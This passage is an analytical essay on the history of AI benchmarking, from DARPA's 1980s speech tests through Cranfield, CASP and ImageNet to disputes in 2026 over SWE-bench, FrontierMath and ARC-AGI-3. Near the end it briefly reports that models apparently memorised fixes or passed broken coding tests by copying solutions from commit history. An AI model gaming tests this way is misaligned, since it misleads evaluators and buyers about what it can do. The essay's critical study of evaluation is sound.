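According to Liberman, researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. They could do this because the scoring was automatic and the software was public. A researcher changed one part of a system, ran the scorer on the development data, and kept the change only if the error rate fell. People in the field call this hill climbing, and Liberman says it was a new idea to many of the researchers. Hill climbing would have been impossible with the kind of evaluation John Carroll had run for ALPAC, because people had to read and rate every translation.

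In 2002, translation got its own automatic score, BLEU, which compares a system's output with several human translations of the same text. When Franz Och proposed letting a computer do the hill climbing on BLEU, Church and Hestness found the idea disturbing, because a program that searches through enough candidate translations ought to find bad ones that happen to score well. They report that it worked remarkably well, apparently somewhat to their surprise.

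Regular testing helped outsiders more than established figures. In the 1987 contest, Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules. BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the observable result of a chain of hidden states and estimates its probabilities from recordings. John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. If this was the test with four speakers and 100 sentences, the win could easily have been luck. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won by a wide margin.

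Years of argument had not produced that result, perhaps because reviewers in computational linguistics, according to Church and Hestness, gave high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to the rest. A group with an unfashionable method and good results therefore had reason to welcome an impartial score. Researchers whose standing rested on reputation were probably less enthusiastic.

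Newcomers no longer had to define a problem and collect their own data before starting, and Liberman reports that many groups joined the evaluations without funding from the programme. This is the best evidence that researchers came to want the tests, since unfunded groups had no grant to protect. But the report comes from Liberman, who was a supporter, and Church and Hestness rely on him when they repeat it.

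Bob Moore's recollections in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* offer some independent testimony about how methods spread. In 1984 he heard Jelinek speak about predicting each word from the few words before it. Moore was steeped in formal grammar and was sure this could not be useful. About five years later he began to meet Jelinek often, including at DARPA's meetings on speech and language, and gradually changed his mind.

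### Water into gasoline, and first grade

Sceptics who sided with Pierce objected to the scheme, in words Liberman quotes: "You can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure." Church and Hestness attribute this objection to the buyers, meaning the Defense Department's side. The objection is logically sound. If speech recognition had been impossible, a well-run test would have shown no progress.

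But test results did improve, and the sceptics turned out to be wrong. Liberman wrote in 2010 that speech recognition and translation had become quite workable in many applications without any major breakthrough, contrary to what many well-informed people had expected. In 2019, Church and Hestness cited companies whose word error rates on a standard set of telephone conversations were within the range of disagreement between human transcribers, though they did not conclude that the machines were as good as people. Still, recognisers had become useful without the native speaker's intelligence that Pierce had thought a general recogniser would need. If results had not improved, testing would still have been useful, because it would have shown that Pierce was right at less cost than another decade of demonstrations.

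Researchers complained that regular testing felt like being back in first grade, "told exactly what to do" and then tested over and over. The complaint was about autonomy, and it was accurate, since DARPA chose the problems, broke them into tasks and invited industrial laboratories to compete with universities. Liberman's obituary of Jelinek attributes the complaint to many researchers, with kindergarten in place of first grade, while Koch and Peterson describe Liberman joking about one colleague who made it. Nobody refuted the complaint. It faded as researchers found the tests useful, and perhaps also because those who hated the tests most moved to other work. The surviving accounts come mainly from researchers who stayed and did well.

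### Numbers in place of trust

The speech case roughly fits two general theories of why institutions turn to figures and checks, though neither was written about speech recognition. The historian of science Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts adopt strict quantitative rules when powerful outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to insist on their own judgement. His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which tightened its cost-benefit analysis of dams and other waterworks because rival agencies and business opponents kept contesting its decisions. French state engineers also calculated, but their position was secure and they kept much more discretion.

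Porter's theory predicts that a field will accept a mechanical score when it is in disgrace but will not have to when it is in favour. Speech research fits the first case well, and the rest of AI fits the second. Koch and Peterson describe how DARPA gave a few leading AI laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions, following J. C. R. Licklider's principle of funding people, not projects. DARPA protected these laboratories even when critics attacked AI in the early 1970s, and this secure elite went without formal evaluation for decades.

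The theory that numbers stand in for trust explains later events less well. If it were right, reliance on numbers should have eased once trust returned, but speech and language researchers relied on scores more heavily as their field grew richer and more respected. Information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents, also fits the theory poorly. Church and Hestness say that it had promoted shared tasks since the 1960s, when almost everyone at its main conference was a student of Gerard Salton or Karen Spärck Jones, or a student of one of their students. Personal trust should have been enough in a community that small, but its members used numbers anyway, presumably because they found them informative.

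Michael Power, a professor of accounting, was more suspicious of checking itself. In *The Audit Society* (1997), prompted by the spread of auditing in Britain, he argued that checks can become rituals that reassure people without giving them much information. Auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control rather than the work those systems are supposed to control. The organisation may respond by keeping what it does for the auditors separate from its actual work, or people may reshape their work around whatever the audit can check.

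The first possibility was that laboratories would put on a performance twice a year and otherwise carry on as before. The hourly testing counts strongly against that, and so does the design of the tests. NIST scored the systems' output on new recordings, whereas an auditor of the kind Power describes would have inspected the laboratories' quality-control procedures. The second possibility is much closer to what happened. Researchers reorganised their work around the score, and the arguments since have been about whether they went too far.

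### What the score left out

DARPA's test sentences were new to the systems, but they usually came from the same kind of source as the training data. Real users talk about new subjects in new places. Jack Godfrey, whose name is on the standard collection of telephone conversations, noticed a large gap between how systems did in these contests and how they did on the work sponsors wanted done. Church and Hestness (2019) call this Godfrey's gap. They think that warning sponsors to expect different results in practice is a lame excuse, and that the evaluations should deal with the problem. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, still described leading systems that had impressive benchmark results but struggled to carry over from one use to another. A withheld test set prevents memorising, but it doesn't show how a system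 will cope with speech unlike anything in the collection, which was much of what the sponsor wanted to know.

Church and Hestness also worry that the field has exchanged "content-free debates" for "mindless metrics". Papers report better and better numbers with less and less explanation, and publication depends on the numbers. Pierce's old complaint could be made again. The original method included a meeting at which people explained what they had done. These explanations were the part meant to produce knowledge, and a culture that keeps the leaderboard but loses interest in explanation has dropped that part. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) describe their discipline's growing obsession with tables of numbers and argue that the tables are irrelevant to knowledge.

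Reported gains can also be less reliable than they look. Liberman says that progress usually comes from many small steps, and that a 1% improvement is a reason to celebrate. But a gain that small may not be real, and leaderboards rarely report error bars, as Church and Hestness point out. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above scores, cites studies in which the ranking of methods depended heavily on the choice of test set, and others in which random variation between training runs was large enough to hide the reported gains. A single table in a paper gives almost no protection against these problems, but repeated testing over many years gives some.

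Koch and Peterson make the broadest criticism, arguing that benchmarks turned AI into a "monoculture". If a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest course is to improve the current best method slightly, so fewer people work on anything else. They searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for terms linked to five approaches. Work on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while work on the others stayed level and so shrank as a share of the fast-growing field. Researchers also used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables that give only accuracy have largely replaced those plots.

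It is hard to blame benchmarks alone for narrowing the field, because they had been in use since 1987 and machine learning was full of competing approaches for the next 25 years. Koch and Peterson explain that peer review, mathematical theory and the limits of computers kept the variety going until large data sets and fast graphics chips gave neural networks a decisive lead. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later statement of the same argument, describes a symbiosis. Benchmarks favoured large networks, and because nobody could easily explain how large networks worked, it became harder to judge them by anything except benchmarks. That seems more plausible than blaming testing alone. Counting papers also can't show whether the neglected approaches would have succeeded.

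Defenders of benchmarks can cite several decades of results. In Liberman's summary, error rates fall by a fixed percentage a year until they approach a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt grants most of the case against benchmarks but points to their undeniable success in driving progress. He adds that benchmarks worked even though later researchers broke the most basic statistical rule by putting test sets online for everyone to use instead of locking them away. The critics don't really dispute the gains. Koch and Peterson themselves say that AI's most dramatic progress came after the field gave up its autonomy, and largely because it did. Iranmanesh (2026) doesn't call benchmarking a mistake either, but asks what is lost when evaluation is so concentrated.

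Earlier testing might have ended work on the hidden Markov model. The model had existed since the 1960s, but for years computers were too slow and recordings too few to show what it could do. Its results in the tests of 1987 and 1988 protected it from people who thought it was dumb engineering. If DARPA had run the same contest in 1970 and given the money to the winner, the model might well have finished last.

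## Does a loss of credibility usually lead to testing?

DARPA had reasons to test speech recognisers in 1986 that would have applied even if Pierce had never attacked the field. An engineer at Bell Laboratories had offered other groups a common test set in 1963, and IBM already compared its own systems by testing them. Researchers wanted to share the cost of data, and anyone buying a recogniser would have wanted figures to compare. If one of these was reason enough, Pierce's attacks do much less to explain why DARPA began testing.

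Liberman, by contrast, states that DARPA's key motive at first seems mainly to have been to persuade sceptics. He wrote this 24 years later and cites no memo or budget request, and the word "mainly" leaves room for other motives. But he also writes that the method's advantages for managing research became clear soon after the tests had begun, so those advantages can't have been the reason for starting.

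### Other reasons to test in 1986

IBM took up speech recognition in 1972 to find a use for more computing power, not to win back a sponsor. In his 2009 speech *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek recalls that IBM's managers feared computers would soon be powerful enough for every customer's needs, and somebody suggested that recognising speech would use a great deal of computing. Around 1978 the speech group set out to recognise sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. It promised management a system that could more or less keep up with a speaker by 1984. Jelinek says it kept the promise, though speakers had to pause between words and the group trained the system separately for each of them.

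The group also measured how hard its tasks were, because an error rate means little without that. ARPA's contractors in the 1970s had used the average number of words that the grammar allowed at each point, which Jelinek calls a "false measure". Suppose a grammar allows one word at half the points in a sentence and 99 words at the other half. The average is 50, although half the time the system has no choice to make. IBM's alternative was perplexity,

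$$PP = 2^{H}$$

where *H* is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits. If all the permitted words are equally likely, *H* in this example is (log₂ 1 + log₂ 99)/2, or about 3.3, and the perplexity is about 10.

So Wayne could adopt a way of working that had been in use for years. IBM had also taught its statistical methods to outsiders, in Italy in 1980 and at MIT in 1983. IBM's earlier work explains the form of DARPA's tests, but not why DARPA made them compulsory or wanted NIST to score them. IBM had managed without an outside scorer, presumably because its managers could see for themselves whether the group had kept its promise.

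DARPA seems to have taken up the idea of sharing data too late for it to explain the tests. Jelinek says that in 1987, a year after Wayne's programme began, he visited Wayne's boss, Jack Schwartz, and told him that the United States needed something like the British National Corpus, a large collection of English that Geoffrey Leech was then assembling. Schwartz gave Wayne the job at once. The resulting Linguistic Data Consortium went to the University of Pennsylvania rather than IBM, because the owners of texts would have charged such a rich company too much. Liberman dates Jelinek's cost-sharing efforts to the mid-1980s, so there may have been earlier conversations. Even so, shared data makes a contest cheaper to run without requiring one, since laboratories can split the cost of a text collection and still judge their own systems.

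In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were proposing ways for a computer to read handwritten characters, but only the inventors had tested each method. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Bill Highleyman and a colleague named Kamentsky made the Bell Laboratories test set by asking 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then putting the resulting 1,800 characters on punched cards. They used the set to test a method whose inventors, Bledsoe and Browning, had reported 78.4% accuracy, and it scored 19.6%. In 1963 Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who would pay for copying and shipping. Bledsoe tried again on the new data, training his program on characters from 40 of the writers and testing it on those from the other ten. This was probably the first documented split between training and test data.

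This is close to Pierce's complaint about speech research, and it came from the company where he was an executive. The low score showed that nobody could rely on a figure from an inventor's own data, though it doesn't prove that Bledsoe and Browning had exaggerated, since the new handwriting may have been harder to read. The doubts were among researchers, and Orr and Kang mention no sponsor who threatened to leave. Highleyman called his data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and it did turn out to be temporary. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, benchmarks had some life in the 1960s and "hibernated" through the 1970s. By 1986 somebody had to revive the practice, and nothing connects Highleyman's cards to Wayne's decision.

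The best evidence that buyers wanted evaluation concerns text rather than speech. Palmer and Finin (1989), in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, report on a December 1988 meeting of about 50 people from universities, industry and government. They wrote that as the technology moved slowly into the marketplace, the lack of useful evaluation was becoming "more and more painfully obvious". By then DARPA had been testing speech systems for over a year. Speech also had no very successful commercial product, so few buyers could have been asking for performance figures.

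The need for tests also did not guarantee funding. People at the meeting sketched several tests, but only one was funded. It tested systems that extracted facts from short messages, and Beth Sundheim of a US Navy laboratory ran it in June 1989. A system that robustly handled 60% of the language in the messages could outscore one that handled 80% under ideal conditions. Palmer and Finin thought such scores were just what a buyer would want to know, but were less useful to a developer trying to find out what had gone wrong.

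IBM's example fits Liberman's explanation, since a manager who needed to convince sceptics would have looked for a method and IBM had one. The cost of data and the needs of buyers explain what happened after 1986 better than they explain the choice. Persuasion is still the best account of why testing became a condition of funding, though it depends heavily on Liberman. Allen Sears, who had proposed the first contest, wanted to know what DARPA was getting for its spending, and he might have wanted the same contest even if there had been no sceptics.

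### Crises that passed without tests

The history of British AI research in the 1970s suggests that distrust alone is not enough to produce testing. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a damning report on the field to the research council that funded it. In *A Brief History of AI*, Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) say that the government then reduced its support for AI at universities. They say it restored that support in the 1980s, when a new kind of program was selling well and Japan's government had begun a ten-year plan to invest more than $1.3 billion in intelligent systems. They mention no tests. British officials could have supported renewed funding because they feared falling behind Japan, even if they trusted the researchers no more than before.

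This history is imprecise. It describes the Lighthill and ALPAC reports as aimed mainly at neural networks, although ALPAC's subject was machine translation. It is also short and general, so the fact that it doesn't mention tests is weak evidence that there were none.

Toosi and colleagues add that DARPA, which had funded AI generously in the 1960s, now wanted specific timelines and a concise account of each proposal's deliverables. A funder that has lost confidence can ask for a schedule instead of test results. It is unclear how widely DARPA did this. ARPA's 1971 speech programme had a deadline and numerical targets, but older language researchers remember DARPA grants that required no deliverables. Koch and Peterson also say the agency kept protecting its favourite AI laboratories.

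Expert systems, which sold well in the 1980s, lost the confidence of customers more than that of a government agency. An expert system applies rules that its builders have collected from specialists. MYCIN used about 600 rules, drawn from long interviews, to identify the bacteria behind blood infections and recommend antibiotics. R1, which configured customers' computer orders, brought its owner an extra $40 million in revenue in about four years. Toosi and colleagues say that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by the end of the decade, then collapsed because many companies could not keep their promises. A funding winter followed, in which sponsors largely withdrew from the field. It lasted until the mid-1990s, and researchers began calling their work "informatics" or "analytics".

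The history of expert systems included promises, disappointment and withdrawal, but Toosi and colleagues describe no regular tests of them afterwards. Individual systems could be tested. MYCIN, for example, had matched human specialists and done significantly better than medical interns. But such a comparison needs doctors to judge it, and a buyer can't use its result to assess R1. A company that had wasted money on an expert system could stop buying them, and had little reason to organise a contest for the whole industry.

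Koch and Peterson instead describe a retrenchment of AI funding in the 1980s as the setting for DARPA's turn to benchmarks, which would make this a crisis that did lead to testing. The dates don't fit that reading well. Sears proposed his contest in 1985 and DARPA held it in 1987, while Toosi and colleagues say that by 1988 most American corporations were using expert systems or doing research on them. The market for expert systems was still growing, so its later collapse can't have caused the speech tests. However, DARPA's managers may have tired of AI before the customers did, and the slump may have made it easier to introduce tests to other parts of AI in the 1990s.

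### Tests where no sponsor had walked out

Researchers in information retrieval were testing their methods long before Wayne's programme. In the late 1950s and 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, compared ways of indexing documents by running the same questions against a fixed collection. The US National Science Foundation helped pay for the experiments, which did not follow a collapse in funding.

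Church and Hestness explain how tests of this type work. The organisers supply a collection of documents, a set of queries, and a list of the documents that people have judged relevant to each query. A system then earns two scores:

- **Precision** is the share of the documents it returned that are relevant.
- **Recall** is the share of all the relevant documents that it managed to return.

If a collection holds 20 relevant documents and a system returns 10 documents, 8 of which are relevant, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Returning more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision, so researchers plot one against the other and look for a method that does better along the whole curve. Church and Hestness say information retrieval grew partly out of library schools. A librarian choosing between two ways of indexing a collection needs these figures whether or not anyone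 has made false promises.

In 1992 NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs tests of this kind on much larger collections. TREC was partly a result of the crisis in speech recognition, since DARPA backed it and Liberman lists text retrieval among the areas into which DARPA expanded after its speech tests succeeded. Cranfield came earlier and did not result from that crisis, so it is better evidence that a field can start testing without one.

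In 1994, biologists set up a regular test called the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape by experiment is slow. CASP's organisers collect proteins whose shapes a laboratory has worked out but not yet published, or will soon work out. Teams predict each shape from the amino acid sequence alone, and they cannot tune their methods to the answer because it is unpublished. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

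Freiesleben and Zezulka count CASP among the oldest benchmark challenges in science and mention no loss of support before it began. The US National Institutes of Health has helped pay for CASP, but a laboratory could study protein folding without entering. Thirty years after CASP began, John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize for models that had substantially outperformed all earlier methods there.

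ImageNet also began without demands from a sponsor. University researchers led by Fei-Fei Li released the collection of photographs in 2009, and an annual contest to sort them into categories ran from 2010 to 2017. The field of computer vision was not in crisis, but neural networks had been out of favour for years. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, some language researchers blame this partly on funders, who had neglected ideas that did not score well immediately. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

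If those researchers are right, testing helped push neural networks out and then helped bring them back. The money that followed came largely from industry. Koch and Peterson say that big technology companies invested heavily in larger models and data sets, and began to replace government as the most important outside influence on the field. The companies invested because they saw the result of the contest, though they had not made it a condition of their support, so a test can restore a method's credibility even when no sponsor has required it.

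Companies and private donors also hold contests to get outside help with a problem, and they can do so without any earlier loss of credibility. Netflix offered $1 million for a better way of recommending films and supplied the data. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* says that individuals, companies and universities have used common tasks on problems as different as protein structure and reading ancient scrolls.

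### DARPA's language research after 2001

The history of language research suggests that a field can adopt benchmarks because it has grown. Older faculty members interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* remembered a small community, centred on a few American institutions, in which "everybody knew each other" and researchers vouched for one another's work. One interviewee called it "higher trust". Many interviewees placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field was expanding. Some thought benchmarks came with methods from machine learning and statistics. Others thought researchers needed a new way to track progress once they could no longer follow it through people they knew.

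This could happen without anyone being caught exaggerating. A researcher who knows everyone in the field can judge a surprising claim by who made it, but not when most of the names are unfamiliar. The number of people publishing at the field's main venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. Much of that growth is recent, so the field was less crowded in 2001 than these figures suggest.

Anthony Tether's arrival at DARPA that year is another possible cause. The interviewee who credited him with the demand for metrics summed up the agency's new attitude as "show me the metrics", with the same measurements required every year. No collapse preceded this. If the account is right, a new director's preferences were enough to make a field depend on regular tests.

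But the evidence is thin. The quotations about DARPA's earlier patience and about Tether's metrics all come from the same interviewee. The person who spoke of "higher trust" appears elsewhere in the study as a mid-career researcher, who may have known the old community mainly by reputation. Other interviewees credited Wayne and Sears, whose tests were much earlier. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. Tether may have changed what DARPA required of its grant holders, but most of that shift would have taken place before he arrived.

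The interviewees disagreed about whether the change had done any good. Some missed the old willingness to fund wild ideas, while others said that comparing results on benchmarks had brought people together and helped the field abandon elegant methods that didn't work.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with the two from the 1960s. "No sign" means that the histories do not mention something, which does not prove that it did not happen.

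| Case | Promises | Disappointment | Withdrawal of money | Testing as a condition | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US translation research, from 1966 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not until the 1990s | 1990s |
| US speech research, 1969 to 1986 | Yes, by 1971 | Disputed | Yes, partly for unclear reasons | Yes, from 1986 | 1986 |
| British AI research, from 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign | 1980s |
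| Expert systems, from the late 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes, by customers | No sign | For AI in general, from the mid-1990s |
| Cranfield experiments, from the late 1950s | No sign | No sign | No sign | No | Not needed |
| TREC, from 1992 | No sign | No sign | No sign | Not for the field as a whole | Not needed |
| CASP, from 1994 | No sign | No sign | No sign | No | Not needed |
| ImageNet contest, from 2010 | For neural networks | For neural networks | Partly, for neural networks | No | From technology companies, after 2012 |
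| DARPA language research, from 2001 | No sign | No collapse | No | Yes, on one person's account | Not needed |

Testing can begin without a crisis, as it did with Cranfield and CASP. A crisis also doesn't always lead to testing, since expert systems went through a severe one and came out with no regular tests. Translation research had no regular tests for about 25 years after ALPAC, which makes it harder to attribute the later tests to that crisis.

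DARPA was behind every case in which testing clearly became a condition of funding. It required tests of speech systems in 1986, of translation systems in the 1990s and, on one account, of language research generally after 2001. The agency seems to have adopted a method for speech, found that it worked, and used it again, so these are not three independent examples of distrust leading to testing. The full sequence, in which a sponsor withdraws and then returns on the condition that systems are tested, may have happened only once.

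These nine cases can't show whether a loss of credibility usually leads to testing. They are included because people who write about AI and benchmarks discuss them, and those writers are mostly interested in tests that had lasting influence. The list would probably omit a contest that drew three entrants and closed after a year, or a field that lost its funding and disappeared. The number of cases is also partly a matter of choice, since Cranfield and TREC could be counted as one or two. A few good counterexamples can refute the claim that crises always lead to testing, or that testing always needs a crisis, but estimating how often testing follows a crisis would require a much larger and less selective list.

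Besides a loss of credibility, a dominant funder seems important for making tests compulsory. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that DARPA had both the authority and the resources to make its method the norm. No buyer of expert systems had that power over the industry. But researchers at CASP and ImageNet created lasting tests without a dominant funder, and having one is not always enough. Britain's AI researchers depended heavily on public money in 1973, and there is no sign that funders required tests when the money returned.

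The evidence that a neutral scorer matters is weaker. NIST scored DARPA's speech tests and CASP uses independent assessors, but Highleyman's data became a standard even though he had his own method to test on it. That standard didn't last, perhaps as much because it lacked a sponsor as because it lacked a neutral scorer.

The best-supported explanation for why some losses of credibility led to testing and others didn't is whether people could agree on a score. Koch and Peterson argue on theoretical grounds that formal evaluation needs central control, standard materials and a small number of things to measure. Speech recognisers could all be scored on whether they wrote down the right words. Lighthill was judging a whole field, and each expert system did a different job, so neither case had an obvious shared score.

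The 1988 workshop offers a closer comparison, because the same people tried to design tests for several parts of language at once. The need for evaluation was much the same for syntax (the grammatical structure of sentences) and semantics (their meaning). For syntax, they could compare a program's analysis with one that people had already marked as correct. They made much less progress on semantics, because researchers could not agree on what a correct answer should look like.

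Putting the agreement on syntax into practice still took money. DARPA, General Electric and the Air Force paid for a University of Pennsylvania project to mark up a large collection of sentences. Its designers had to choose markup that people with different theories of grammar could use. A sponsor can sometimes pay for the shared answer key that testing requires, but only if experts already nearly agree on what it should contain.

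## Are claims about what today's models can do meeting the same distrust?

Pierce complained that speech researchers left no clear record of what their systems could do. AI companies now publish benchmark scores with each new model, but in 2026 several of the best-known scores turned out to be unreliable. Developers or the makers of the tests found many of the faults.

### Two coding tests

SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each problem is based on a bug report or change request that programmers have since resolved. The model receives the report or request along with the old code, and its repair must pass hidden tests that came with the programmers' repair.

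Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each. It kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became a standard part of announcements of new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped endorsing SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that nobody could have known from the description. For example, one test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that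 the description didn't mention.

These faults made scores too low, but OpenAI also found a reason why they might be too high. The problems come from public code, which model developers use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some of them, each model could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the description. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggests that it had seen the answers.

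The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore have been unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder one from the data company Scale AI. When Scale AI introduced it, the best models scored about 23%, while most leading models scored over 70% on the older test.

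OpenAI retracted that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers working separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

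By then the best score had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the problems were sound, the broken problems that the top model passed must have made up at least a tenth of the whole set. Some of the broken problems had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also passed by copying the correct solution from the project's own record of changes. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason in mid-June and replaced it with another test, DeepSWE.

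OpenAI had something to gain from its findings. In Artificial Analysis's rankings, OpenAI's coding tool with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. After Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, the tool's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook one of Anthropic's entries. But the findings look sound. Artificial Analysis had acted first and for its own reasons, and OpenAI's February audit had exposed its own model along with its rivals'. This time OpenAI named no replacement and asked for new tests that experienced developers would write for the purpose.

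### Errors in the answers to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Most of them are unpublished, which should prevent the kind of memorising that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The first dispute was over the benchmark's funding. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded it and had apparently told Epoch to keep this quiet until the day of the demonstration. Epoch now discloses both the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to some of the problems.

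The second dispute was about errors in the problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The total rose after people checked the flags. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version of 12 June corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original set. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43, 12 of which Epoch had to correct.

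A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the old scores were probably too low. Epoch's private Tier 4 set has only 41 problems, so one wrong official answer can change a model's score by more than two percentage points, whereas one wrong word in a speech test's reference transcript would barely change the score.

Epoch has also built a test that needs no answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The problems were unsolved when the test was written, so no model could have memorised a solution. Every model gets a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, solved two problems, or 3%.

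### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple but unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and a model's score depends partly on how many actions it takes compared with them.

On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages what it can refer back to. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for its own models, which preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and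 condensed long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness, and 96.7% even with its reasoning setting off.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness five weeks earlier. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and eventually its oldest moves too. With both kept or summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. They pointed out that OpenAI's own products use these settings. The higher score is therefore more relevant to customers of those products. The lower score is better for ARC Prize's purpose of comparing models from different companies through a common interface.

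The trouble came when people compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW admits it also printed. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports both results, labelled by harness. It also declined to call Astra AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

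The choice of harness may matter more than the choice of model. Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own open-source harness, compared with 30.16% with the standard harness. DARPA's speech contests largely avoided this problem because laboratories entered complete recognisers, so each score measured the whole system.

### Scores that changed after publication

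Other figures in OpenAI's announcement of Astra changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. Several changes made Astra look better, but two Anthropic models' scores on a health test rose.

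OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because settings often change in the last days before a launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious. They said companies can rerun a test under different conditions until the score improves, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also noted that OpenAI's technical document did not give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

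Readers of the page could not tell what had changed or why, so Forlini had to reconstruct it. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. When NIST corrected its speech results in 2000, it left the faulty run on display with a label. Chen wants AI companies to adopt a similar rule and explain any change to a published score. The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 model gives some reason to insist on this. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had inflated the model's scores, and Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them.

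### Do buyers rely on the scores?

If customers choose models by their scores, unreliable scores could cost them money. The best direct evidence of how people use scores is now two years old. *More than Marketing?* draws on interviews in September 2024 with 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. The interviewees used benchmarks mainly to compare one model with another. A low score could rule a model out, but a high one was not enough to get it adopted. Academics were fairly content with public benchmarks as a measure of progress. People working on products or policy often found them too unlike real use and wrote their own tests or looked for other evidence.

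The interviewers found some participants through other participants, and 19 people are too few to show how common these habits were. Still, the participants' complaint resembles Godfrey's gap in speech recognition, and it suggests that many professional buyers had discounted published scores well before the audits of 2026.

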